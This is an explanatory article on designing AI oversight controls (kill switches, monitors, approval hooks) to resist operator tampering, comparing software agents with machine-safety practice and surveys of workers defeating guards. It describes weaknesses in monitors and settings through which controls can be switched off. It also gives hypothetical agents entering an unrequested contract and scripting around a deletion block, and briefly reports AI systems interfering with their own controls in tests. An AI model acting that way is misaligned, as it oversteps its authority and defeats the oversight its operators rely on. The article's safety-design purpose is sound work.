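# Should AI oversight controls be built so that operators cannot disable them, or protected by warnings and procedures?

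## What are the controls on an AI system, and who can switch them off?

An oversight control is any means by which people watch, limit, correct or stop an AI system. These controls matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software, such as opening files, changing records, sending messages and paying bills. Most of the controls that companies put on their agents have settings, so somebody can usually turn them off. Whether the people who run the system, its operators, should have that power is a question of engineering and law. A maker can build a control so that operators cannot disable it, or let them disable it and rely on warnings, training and rules. Either choice can do harm, because a disabled monitor will not catch anything when an agent goes wrong, and a control that nobody on site can disable may delay work or a rescue that should go ahead.

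"Operator" here means the person or organisation that runs an AI system or a machine, as distinct from its maker. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also uses the word for makers, importers and distributors (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's two most important roles here are the provider, which develops or commissions an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses an AI system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both. AI systems have sometimes interfered with their own controls in tests, but the question here is about the human operator.

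### Three controls around one agent

A kill switch stops an AI system or cuts off access to it. A monitoring layer is software that records or checks what the system does and can raise an alarm or block an action. An override hook is a point in the system where a person can take over, correct or cancel what it is doing. The AI Act requires something like all three in the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14(4), quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to monitor it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

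Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent can read the folder of invoices and purchase orders, look up vendors and submit payments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, describes a case like this. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. Even if the vendor is approved and the sum is within the limit, renewing the subscription means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

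In a common arrangement, the AI model runs on the provider's computers and the rest of the system runs on the company's. Software called the harness connects the model to its instructions and tools. A gateway may sit between the harness and the company's systems, such as the file store and the payment system, and check each request against policy.

The monitoring layer can collect information at several of these points. Gateway logs show what the agent tried to do and with what authority, and harness logs help explain why. Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents. It alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Monitors miss a lot even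 when nobody has tampered with them. Axios also reported that Anthropic tested its monitor with 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks never set it off, and it reliably caught only eight.

For the invoice agent, an override hook fits most naturally in the payment system. OpenAI advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and to require independent approval for any new commitment. The renewal then waits in a queue until a clerk sees what it is for and accepts or refuses it. A second AI model that reviews payments and recommends caution would be weaker protection, because its advice would not stop a payment. The approval step doesn't protect against everything, since refusing a payment cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as reading a confidential file.

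The kill switch is harder to identify. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, and software companies sell different things under the name. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and that also blocks the credentials the agent needs, Axios reported. ServiceNow, another maker of business software, uses the term for a function that pauses, redirects or stops any agent in a company in a single action, according to Fortune (2026). At Okta, which sells identity and login software, the kill switch is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the server that authorises it. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, the digital passes that let one piece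 of software into another, but the tokens it already holds work until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, because ending a task may leave a valid token in another service, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. A responder who wants to stop the invoice agent's payments has to do both, then check whether any money has left.

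An automatic kill switch has a different weakness, because somebody has to specify in advance which events trip it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this will often be impossible for agents working in new situations. Few companies, for example, would have thought to list the subscription renewal.

### Who could switch them off

The first person who might switch off a control is the user, such as the clerk who supervises the invoice agent or a developer working with a coding agent. Users seldom need technical skill to defeat a control (deliberately disable, remove or get around it), and often they can do it by changing a setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "bypass mode" that skips its requests for permission. A company can turn that mode off through a central policy, and developers cannot turn it back on in their own settings.

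The company's administrator writes the policy and can remove restrictions for everyone that individual users cannot remove themselves. When the policy comes from Anthropic's servers, only people with the Owner or Primary Owner role in the company's account can edit it. Anthropic advises companies to restrict that access to trusted staff, since a change affects every user in the organisation.

The provider runs the model and may also run the harness and the rest of the platform. In that case, it controls any monitoring on its side, and the company may be unable to inspect that monitoring. Under OpenAI's division of responsibilities, the company still decides which data the agent may reach and when a payment needs approval. A provider could therefore stop serving the model or switch off its own monitor, yet be unable to remove an approval rule inside the company's payment system.

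An outsider who steals a credential gains whatever powers it carries, so a thief with an Owner's password can rewrite the policy. OpenAI lists abuse of stolen authority and tampering with controls and audit records among the attacks that companies should test for.

The claim that a control "cannot be disabled" is meaningful only if it specifies who cannot disable it and what access they have. A control is tamper-resistant when a specified kind of person, with specified access, would find it hard to disable. Someone else may be able to disable the same control easily.

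Whether someone can switch off a policy file on a laptop depends on whether they can write to the place where it is stored. *Managed settings (organization policy)*, Snowflake's documentation for its coding tool, describes the usual method: the policy sits in a system directory that only someone with administrator or "root" rights can write to, so an ordinary user cannot override it with a configuration file or a typed command. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the file. Anthropic's Claude Code can also read a policy from a part of the Windows registry that ordinary users can write to, but it ignores that source whenever a policy from an administrator is present. Anthropic notes that on Linux running inside Windows, the user can write to the usual system directory for the policy.

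If Claude Code starts on a machine that has never received the company's server-delivered policy and cannot fetch it, the program by default shows a warning and continues without it. Any policy stored on the device still applies. Anthropic can require the server policy before a session starts, and a company can set the program to exit when the fetch fails. The stricter setting prevents sessions from running without the server policy, but Anthropic says it also means nobody can start Claude Code when Anthropic's server is unreachable. A company has to decide whether it would rather risk sessions without that policy or a loss of access.

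### Stopping the AI and disabling the stop

"Switch it off" can mean stopping an AI system or disabling its safety controls. It should usually be easy to press a system's stop button and hard to disconnect that button.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety rules for machines, already requires an emergency stop that is clearly visible, quickly accessible and working at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. Once someone gives the stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. Guards and other protective devices must not be easy to bypass.

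For the invoice agent, this means the clerk should be able to pause it as soon as a payment looks odd, without asking anyone, but should not be able to delete the pause function, silence the monitor or remove the approval rule. Restarting is a separate decision, and OpenAI recommends that companies write down in advance what has to happen before work resumes.

The asymmetry exists because the two mistakes have different consequences. If a clerk pauses the agent needlessly, some invoices are late and everyone soon notices, but disabling the pause function may cause no visible trouble for months, until somebody needs it.

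Stopping an AI system is not always safe. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. An agent halted halfway through a batch of payments may leave accounts that don't match the bank's records. The AI Act therefore calls for a halt "in a safe state", and the machinery regulation exempts machines from having an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. Almost any user could be allowed to pause a single session, but a thief or an angry employee could harm a company by halting its whole account. The IT Brew article also raises the question of who presses the button when the agent is part of purchased software, the vendor or the customer's head of IT. Bills before the US Congress have begun to address shutdown.

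### Building it in, making tampering visible, or relying on rules

There are three ways to protect a control from its operator. One is to build it in so that it is hard to disable. Another is to let people disable it but make sure that others find out. The third is to leave it open and tell people not to touch it.

The first two differ in the way a lock differs from a seal. Johnston (2006), who had long experience of testing both at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, draws this distinction in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*. Locks delay, complicate and discourage entry, though they rarely keep out a determined person. Seals leave evidence that somebody has been inside, because they are often easy to break and difficult to repair, but they do not resist entry. Johnston objects to calling a seal "tamper-resistant", since a seal that nobody could disturb would record nothing. Some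 devices, such as the barrier seals on freight containers, combine a lock and a seal.

A control is tamper-evident when disabling it leaves a trace that others will see. Software can do this with a log, and the European Union requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate or not. The weak point is that people may miss the trace. Johnston and colleagues asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had quickly opened with readily available tools, and the experts did no better than chance. A log also depends on its readers, and it is worth little if the person who disabled the control can edit it. When Claude Code starts without the company's server policy, the warning appears in the session of the developer whom the policy restrains, so an administrator who wants evidence of tampering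 needs the record to go somewhere else.

Warnings, training and rules cost little to introduce and let people use judgement in cases the designer did not foresee. But they work only if people follow them, which is one reason safety engineers rank them below removing a hazard or guarding against it.

European product law requires makers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Union defines for machinery as use that the instructions do not intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, an office worker carrying boxes might wedge open a self-closing fire door with a chair and leave it open all afternoon. No manual recommends this, but it is easy to predict. *Design to fail* (Schaub and Badke-Schaub, 2024) gives a more dangerous example, a technician who carries out maintenance without properly turning off the machine, and lists distraction,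 fatigue and routine among the ordinary causes of such errors. The AI Act's definition is nearly the same, but adds that misuse may also arise from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

A clerk who faces two hundred approval requests from the invoice agent on the last day of the month might set them all to approve automatically. The designer can foresee this misuse but must still decide how to respond. The designer could lock the setting, report the change to a manager, or reduce the number of requests. Some buildings take an approach similar to the last one with fire doors, using magnets to hold them open until the alarm sounds so that nobody needs to prop them open with a chair. OpenAI says that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards tools with less oversight, which is a practical reason to consider reducing the requests.

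## Why do safety engineers put design before warnings?

Safety engineers follow an order of preference called the hierarchy of controls. They remove a danger if they can, put a guard between it and people if they can't, and use warnings and training for whatever risk remains. In *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, Laughery and Wogalter give the example of a hair spray maker replacing a flammable propellant with one that doesn't burn. A guard can be an object, such as the rail on a baby's crib, or a procedure, such as requiring a doctor's prescription for a drug. Laughery and Wogalter put training and workplace rules in much the same class as warnings, because all of them work mostly by informing people and influencing what they do.

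### The three-step method

ISO 12100, the basic international standard for designing safe machines, sets out this order as a "three-step method". Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces the 2010 edition in full. Before the first step, the designer describes how people will use the machine, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. The standard assumes that any hazard will eventually hurt someone if nobody does anything about it.

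The designer begins with inherently safe design, which means changing the machine so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. If two moving parts could crush a hand, the designer can widen the gap until a hand passes through safely, or narrow it until no hand fits. Limiting the force or speed of a part can have the same effect. These changes protect people without requiring them to do anything or even know about the hazard.

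Where such changes are impractical or leave too much risk, the designer adds safeguards such as fixed covers and interlocked gates. An interlock prevents a machine from running unless a safety condition is met. Protection now depends on workers leaving the guards in place and working. The standard also puts emergency stops at this level, among its complementary measures. Under this scheme, a kill switch leaves the hazard in place and limits the damage once something has gone wrong, provided that somebody presses it in time.

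The last step is information for use, which covers warning signs, alarms, instructions and advice on training and protective equipment. At this step, protection depends mostly on what the person at risk does. Designers may not substitute information for safe design or safeguarding. Where either is practicable, they also may not rely on workers' training or experience. After each step, they estimate the risk again and check whether the measure has created a new hazard.

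Other versions split the steps further. Green's *Safety Hierarchy* lists several, including a six-step order from Manuele's *On the Practice of Safety* (2003). The table applies Manuele's order to an imaginary workshop that cleans greasy metal parts in a tank of solvent that gives off harmful fumes.

| Manuele's order | In the workshop | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard through design | Make the parts by a method that leaves no grease | Nothing |
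| Substitute a less hazardous method or material | Clean them with soapy water | Take ordinary care |
| Fit safety devices | Add a lid with an interlock, so that the tank heats only when shut | Leave the interlock working |
| Provide warning systems | Install an alarm for fumes | Hear it, know what it means and leave |
| Apply administrative controls | Limit each worker's time at the tank | Remember the limit and keep to it every shift |
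| Provide protective equipment | Hand out respirators | Wear one that fits, every time |

Authors disagree about the lower rows, and Green thinks that training will sometimes be better than a warning. But every version ranks measures low if they depend on the user's behaviour, so Green suggests sorting measures only by how far they depend on it. A guard that nobody can tamper with, and that separates people completely from the hazard, then belongs with design. A guard that workers can remove, forget or disable belongs one class lower, and warnings, training, procedures and protective clothing come last. Making a control hard to defeat therefore moves it to a higher class, so an approval rule that only an administrator can change ranks above the same rule with an off switch in the user's settings.

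### Why warnings come last

The argument for the ranking has three premises:

1. A warning prevents harm only if the person at risk notices it, understands it, believes it, remembers it and acts on it, every time the danger arises.
2. People do not manage all of this every time.
3. A design measure prevents harm whether or not they do.

If these are true, design is the more reliable choice wherever a designer could practicably use either.

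Laughery and Wogalter point out that people may not see or hear a warning, may not understand it, or may understand it and still not comply. If each of the five conditions in the first premise held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Repetition makes a failure more likely. A worker who clears a jam ten times a day does so 2,000 times in a 200-day working year, and would still lapse about twice a year if they followed the warning 99.9% of the time. These numbers are invented, and most lapses injure nobody, but a workplace may have hundreds of such workers.

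Some warnings need to be heeded only once, such as a label that persuades a shopper not to buy a product. Nor does a warning always have to reach the person at risk. In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"* describes serious accidents in the 1970s, when small children crawled into electrical transformer boxes that had been left unlocked. The makers couldn't remove the high voltage, since the boxes exist to carry it. They tried to make the boxes harder to get into, and added a label called "Mr. Ouch" to frighten children and alert parents. The article's author knows of no child hurt by a box with this label since it appeared in the early 1980s, and thinks the label mostly worked. It may have, but the makers also changed access to the boxes, so we can't tell from this record how much the label helped.

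People do not always heed warnings. Green explains that they get tired, work under pressure, see others ignore a warning without coming to harm, and learn over a lifetime that warnings are common and accidents rare. Warnings work best on newcomers who already believe there is a risk, and worst on people who see no danger, who need them most. Enforcement helps, as when drivers slow down near a police radar gun, but it costs money, and warnings are attractive mainly because they are cheap.

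Reclining a car seat while the car is moving is an example of a danger that people don't see. The shoulder belt loses contact with the body and no longer restrains it properly. Virtually all car makers warn against this in the owner's manual, but Laughery and Wogalter cite studies in which most people were unaware of the hazard, although they understood it once somebody pointed it out.

A design measure requires no action from the person at risk, but it does depend on a designer anticipating the hazard and on someone maintaining the machine. ISO 12100 describes such measures only as "likely to remain effective", whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. A design change can also replace one hazard with another. Hair sprays once used chlorofluorocarbons, which the United States and other countries banned because they damage the ozone layer. According to Laughery and Wogalter,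 the ban reduced a danger to the environment but made hair spray more dangerous to users.

The design must also be practicable. Makers could build car seats that do not recline to an unsafe angle, but they believe customers want the feature, and they argue that a tired driver can stop and use it to rest. Laughery and Wogalter describe an interlock that would keep the feature but prevent the car from driving off with a seat too far back and the seat from reclining while the engine was running. They find other cases easier, such as a turkey fryer that holds a large pot of hot oil on three tall legs and comes with a warning to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg or a ring around the base would make the fryer much steadier for little or no extra cost, so they would make that change and keep the warning.

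### An approval step before an agent deletes data

Suppose the invoice agent also tidies the folder it works in, and the company fears it will delete records the company still needs. The hierarchy gives an order for considering the options.

The company could remove the agent's ability to delete files by giving it a credential that only lets it read and add them. This protection would work even if nobody was paying attention. However, deletion is only one way to lose data. An agent that can still edit files could overwrite an invoice with a blank page. A more thorough design would keep earlier versions of every file somewhere the agent cannot reach, so that deleting or overwriting a file would do little harm. This might create a new problem, because confidential records would survive after the company meant to get rid of them.

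Removing an ability also makes the agent less useful. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build agents, found that reducing risk often meant limiting the features that made a product an agent, including its autonomy and use of tools. If the company wanted the agent to clear out duplicate files, the agent would need to be able to delete them.

The next option is to block the deletion. The agent keeps its delete function, and the gateway between the agent and the file store refuses any request to use it on the invoice folder. The clerk who supervises the agent still doesn't have to do anything. But the block now depends on whoever writes the gateway's policy, and it works only if every request passes through the gateway.

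A confirmation request can also act as a guard, since no file is deleted until the clerk agrees, but procedural guards vary in how much judgement they need. Some punch presses run only while the worker holds down two switches, one with each hand, which keeps both hands clear even if the worker is distracted. A confirmation request protects the files only if the clerk reads it, works out which files will be deleted, and refuses when they should be kept. In practice it may be little more reliable than a warning, and even less reliable if the clerk can set requests to be approved automatically.

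Finally, the company could write a rule against deleting records. A rule for staff is an ordinary administrative control. The company could also put the rule in the agent's instructions, but if the model misread or ignored it, nothing would stop the deletion. Although the model is not the person at risk, the protection depends on its behaviour, just as a warning depends on a worker's.

People who work with AI call nearly all of these measures "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a study of AI guardrails, raises the question of whether the idea is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. The hierarchy shows why more precision would help. The guardrail on a mountain road is a physical barrier that can stop a car whose driver has fallen asleep. But a buyer who hears that an agent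 has "guardrails" against deletion can't tell whether it is unable to delete files or has only been told not to.

Some recent guidance does not rank controls. For each way a multi-agent system might fail, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists several controls and lets the organisation choose, because the same failure may be trivial in one deployment and serious in another. That is a good reason to vary the amount of protection, but some kinds of protection are still more reliable than others. An unranked list also makes it easy to pick the cheapest control, which will often be a warning or a rule.

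The company can combine these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that current techniques for managing AI risk have flaws but give much stronger protection when developers layer them. Laughery and Wogalter take a similar view of the hierarchy, in which a danger sign is still useful on a fence around a power station. The invoice folder could have protected copies, a block on deleting recent records and a confirmation step for deleting older ones.

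### A rule of thumb or a finding?

Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the hierarchy, wrote in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research", as quoted in In Compliance Magazine. He thought that counterexamples could disprove its general validity. Cars and aircraft have hundreds of hazards that nobody can eliminate or guard against, and a separate warning for each would produce so many that they would lose their effect. This shows that the better measures are not always available, but a counterexample to the ranking would have to show a warning outperforming a design change that was available.

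Some evidence also supports the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review of 100 studies covering 120 interventions, found that engineering controls reduced accidents more than other approaches did. They worked best when they did not depend on workers deciding to use them, which fits the argument about warnings. However, only about a third of the studies were of high quality. The review also counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so its main finding supports ranking engineering above persuasion but cannot confirm the full order of Manuele's list.

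An article in In Compliance Magazine makes a more practical objection, that the hierarchy contains no test for when a design change costs too much, or spoils the product so badly, that a guard or warning will do. Its example is gas water heaters, whose pilot lights could ignite vapour from petrol stored and spilled nearby. The industry first put new warnings on heaters and petrol cans and ran an education programme. Four years later it decided to enclose the pilot light and move it higher as well. The whole effort took 17 years and cost millions of dollars. Although no ranking could have determined how much the makers should spend, the hierarchy can fix the order in which companies consider their options, so that one which goes straight to a warning has to explain why it passed over the alternatives.

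### Guards that come off and hazards that adapt

People can bypass guards as well as ignore warnings. In the 1980s many chain saws had a guard over the tip of the bar to stop the saw from kicking back towards the user's face. Users had to remove the guard for some cuts, and many did not bother to put it back. The guard therefore depended on the user's diligence, much as a warning does.

ISO 12100 requires designers to consider what incentives people will have to defeat a safeguard, for example because it slows production or is awkward to use. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, adds the chain saw's problem, where a safeguard prevents somebody from doing a task at all. The possibility that people will remove a guard is one reason the hierarchy prefers eliminating a hazard to guarding against it. It is also a reason not to treat any guard as a complete solution.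 The saw makers had other options, such as a chain less prone to kickback or a device to stop the chain when kickback occurred, which would have given users less reason to interfere.

Software adds ways to bypass a safeguard. The 2010 standard warns that people may get round programmable safeguards unless the design restricts access to the software. It also tells designers to identify any safety functions that are not separate from the machine's other functions. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that a third draft, published in August 2026 after voters rejected two earlier ones, drops this identification requirement. Identifying such functions would be useful for AI agents, since a coding agent's permission prompts may be part of the same program that the developer configures for everyday work.

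A more fundamental objection is that the hierarchy was developed around hazards that do not adapt, such as saw blades. An AI agent that cannot use the delete command may write a short program that removes the file instead. Designers also find it harder to predict how people will use an AI agent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature because a system's abilities depend on its prompts, tools and connections to other software. ISO's 2025 draft adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the possible causes of a malfunction, but keeps the three steps in the same order.

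Putting design before warnings still seems right for AI agents. Machine designers have always had to deal with adaptive workers who want the guard out of the way. An agent's ability to find another route also undermines instructions more than hard limits, because an instruction depends on the agent complying, while withholding a credential works whatever the agent tries, as long as no other route leads to the same result. That condition is difficult to meet. Designers have to define the hazard by its effect, such as lost data, instead of by a particular command, and they should be slow to claim they have eliminated a hazard from a system that can write its own tools.

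### The systems-safety view

Systems safety, an approach associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, holds that harm can come from the way parts interact even when none of them has failed. Suppose the company backs up its invoice folder every night. At noon one day, the agent asks to delete some files that arrived that morning, and the clerk agrees, believing they have been backed up. The files are lost even though the backup, the agent and the approval step all worked as designed. Ranking the safeguards one by one would not reveal this problem. On this view, safety depends on the whole organisation: who gives instructions to whom, what they find out about the results, and whether they can act in time.

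In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods of this kind, including one that Leveson helped develop, to a typical AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. They reconstructed the company from public documents, which describe many technical controls, such as access limits, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (closed environments where an agent can run without reaching other systems). But the documents do not name the people who write the policies behind those controls. Reviewers check individual code changes, but nobody has the stated task of checking whether many small policy changes have together loosened the system. The documents name someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but nobody with authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that people in these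 roles may exist inside real companies. They also found that a correct intervention can fail because it comes too late, and questioned whether monitoring that lags by 30 minutes can keep up with how fast an agent acts.

The hierarchy does not solve these problems well by itself. It helps a designer choose a measure for a known hazard, while systems analysis looks for hazards in how an organisation runs. Workplace evidence supports using both. The review of safety interventions found strong evidence that measures aimed at groups or organisations achieve more than those aimed at individuals, and that combinations of measures work particularly well when they include engineering controls.

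ISO 12100 partly addresses this by requiring designers to consider maintenance, ease of use and whether the protective measures are compatible with one another. But it does not cover what happens after the sale, including the supervision and working procedures that the user's organisation provides. That may be acceptable for machines, because most of the hazard is already present when they leave the factory. With an AI agent, the customer decides much of what it can reach and do, and can change those decisions at any time. Someone in the company therefore needs to be responsible for the block on deleting invoices, reviewing what the policy has come to allow, with the authority to tighten it.

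## How often do people disable safety devices on machines, and why?

The best figures on how often people defeat machine guards come from Germany's statutory accident insurers, which also inspect workplaces. Their study of metalworking firms, published in 2006, estimated that just under 37% of the protective devices on machines were disabled, either permanently or for particular tasks. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later survey by DGUV, now the insurers' umbrella body, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. By respondents' estimates, 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently.

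### Has it become less common?

The two figures don't measure the same thing, so the ten-point difference between them can't be read as a fall. The insurers themselves have described the 37% inconsistently. In its press release on the 2006 study, DGUV wrote that tampering affected at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines. But the questionnaire, reprinted in an annex, asked what percentage of the protective devices on machines people had defeated permanently, and what percentage temporarily. The average answers were 14.11% and 22.72%, which add up to just under 37%. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), an article by three of the researchers, also gives percentages of protective equipment. The 37% therefore refers to devices, and only to those in metalworking.

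The share of machines with a disabled safety device can be higher than the share of devices disabled, because one machine can have several devices. Suppose a workshop has ten machines with four guards each, and workers have removed one guard from each of four machines. They have disabled 10% of the guards, but 40% of the machines are missing one.

The two studies also covered different industries. The later survey took in all of trade and industry, and its estimates varied a lot by sector. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 39.6% of machines in wood and metal firms, the closest match to the original study, and on 22.4% in the chemical industry. Although 39.6% is close to the original study's 37%, the two studies don't establish whether the rate declined or stayed the same.

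Both studies also rest on opinion. Researchers for the first collected 940 questionnaires in 2004, mostly at the insurers' training centres. About 65% of the answers came from inspectors or firms' safety engineers. The later survey recruited people at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media, and almost 70% were safety professionals. People who have seen a lot of tampering may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Nobody in either study counted guards across a representative sample of factories, and the estimates varied widely. In 2004 the firms' safety engineers put the total at about 32% of devices and the inspectors at about 38%. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes the aim of the first study as a "rough estimate".

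In the later survey, 57.3% of respondents thought that people defeated safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, and 18.5% thought they did so on more. This is some evidence of a decline, but it relies on the memory of people whose job is to reduce the defeating of safeguards.

It is much clearer that the practice is common. Even if the true figure were half the recent estimate, about one machine in seven would have a defeated safeguard. The consequences can be serious, though they are hard to count because German accident statistics do not record tampering as a cause. In the later survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard in a company they worked for or supervised. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) cites the death of an apprentice at a glass-grinding machine after somebody had removed its light barrier. A court gave the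 company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the tampering.

### Which guards, and during which jobs?

People defeat some kinds of safeguard much more than others. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as a door with an interlock. Fewer respondents (32.1%) said the same of fixed guards, such as fences, and only 14.9% said it of devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats.

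DGUV attributes the difference to how much each safeguard interferes with the work. A worker has to open and close a door for every intervention, and the door may block the view. A light barrier stops the machine when a hand breaks the beam, but otherwise doesn't interfere. This explanation is plausible, but a light barrier may also be harder to bypass than a door switch, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

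The jobs respondents named most often were finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairing it (51.1%), which suggests the same motive. In all three, the worker may need to stand close and watch the parts move, which a guard prevents. If the maker has not provided a safe way to do this, the worker can either defeat the guard or leave the job undone.

The 2006 study looked more closely at 202 actual cases of defeated safeguards, which inspectors found on routine visits or learned about from staff. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, by which a maker declares that a product meets European rules. DGUV found that defeating the safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and that in three-quarters of cases nobody needed to make or buy a tool or key. Where people had defeated a guard for automatic running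 or set-up, about 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that work with the guard in use.

In 69% of cases, workers who had defeated a safeguard for a particular task did not restore it before the machine went back to running automatically. This is dangerous because the next person at the machine may not know that the guard no longer works. Only about a third of the workers said they told colleagues.

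Most workers (83%) thought defeating guards benefited the company, and less than 3% called it a sporting challenge. In the 68 cases with an estimate, clearing a fault with the safeguard working would have taken 59% longer on average. Workers also rated the danger from the defeated device at 2.53 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors and safety engineers rated it at 4.23. The researchers think this is because each day without an accident makes the machine seem safer to workers.

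Machine makers sometimes helped customers defeat safety devices. In 19 of the 202 cases, the maker's service or installation staff had shown the customer how to do it, and in ten the machine came with the means, such as a code or a key. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a maker's employees defeat safeguards on site.

### What British machinists thought the guards were for

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned a two-year study of computer-controlled machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines. The resulting report was RR974, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*. The study was qualitative and covered a small sample of small and medium-sized firms, so it gives no national rate of interlock defeat, and HSE warns that the findings may not hold for the whole industry. It is more useful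 for the reasons managers, supervisors and machinists gave.

The operators regarded bypassing interlocks as normal. They did it when setting up a job, testing a program, clearing away metal shavings or removing rough edges from a part. They complained that they could not see the work properly through the guard, and that some guards did not suit unusually shaped parts. The most common method was to put a spare or dummy key in the door switch, so that the machine behaved as if the door were shut. Others removed the switch or the whole guard.

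The machinists accepted that interlocks were necessary, but considered the standard guards on some machines impractical and often believed that those guards were there to protect the manufacturer from legal trouble. A worker who believes this has little reason to put the guard back. More training might correct the belief, but workers would still have trouble seeing through the window.

HSE groups the influences on workers who defeat interlocks into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing factors. For example, a belief that the guard is useless could predispose a worker to defeat its interlock, a spare key in the toolbox could make it possible, and a foreman who praises fast work could reinforce the habit.

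### How much difference do managers make?

About half of the later German respondents (50.7%) knew of a case where a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated defeating, at least in some circumstances, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. The relative gap was wider for permanent defeating, at 10.9% and 5.7%. DGUV reports an accident rate of 36.8% where managers tolerated defeating and 17.9% where they did not.

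DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' influence, which is probably right, but the survey cannot show how much of the difference managers cause. Small firms reported more tolerance of defeating safety devices and more defeated machines (37.1%, against 23.1% in large firms), but they were also less likely to consider the problem when buying equipment. Some managers may tolerate this because their machines are badly designed and the work would otherwise stop.

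Stefan Otto, who wrote the survey report, says in Eurogip's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* that managers are the best protection until every workplace has user-friendly devices that nobody can manipulate. However, respondents thought safety devices were defeated on more than a fifth of machines even where managers did not tolerate it. Strict management seems to help, but much of the problem remains.

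### Measuring the incentive

After the 2006 study, the insurers developed a matrix for assessing how much incentive people have to defeat a particular safeguard. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) describes the method. The assessor lists every task people do on the machine, including rare ones such as cleaning and repair. For each task, somebody who knows the machine says whether it is done in an operating mode meant for it, and whether it can be done without defeating the safeguard. If either answer is no, the assessor rates the incentive "high" for that task and goes on to the next.

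Otherwise, the assessor asks what the worker would gain if the safeguard weren't there. Each possible benefit, such as faster work or a better view, scores 0 for none, + for a slight gain or ++ for a clear one. The incentive is "low" if every score is 0 and "present" if at least one is + or ++.

The example in the table is a hypothetical milling machine with an interlocked door. The machine stops whenever the door opens, the window is small, and there is no setup mode.

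| Task | Possible in a suitable mode, with the door in use? | Gain in speed | Gain in view | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic production | Yes | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Changing the workpiece | Yes | + | 0 | Present |
| Finding a fault | Yes | + | ++ | Present |
| Setting up a new job | No, because the worker must watch the cutter approach the part | Not scored | Not scored | High |

The door's overall rating is "high", the worst in the table. The method does not allow averaging, because workers who disable a safety device for a rare task may never re-enable it. If the machinist sets up a new job once a month and leaves a spare key in the switch, the door no longer protects anybody during automatic production, even though the incentive to disable it was low there.

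The table also shows what to change. The maker could add a set-up mode in which the cutter moves only at a safe, limited speed while the door is open. The machinist could then set up the machine without a spare key, and the rating for setting up would fall to "present" if the slow speed delayed the work, or to "low" if it didn't. A larger window would help with finding faults. Telling the machinist not to use a spare key would not change any rating.

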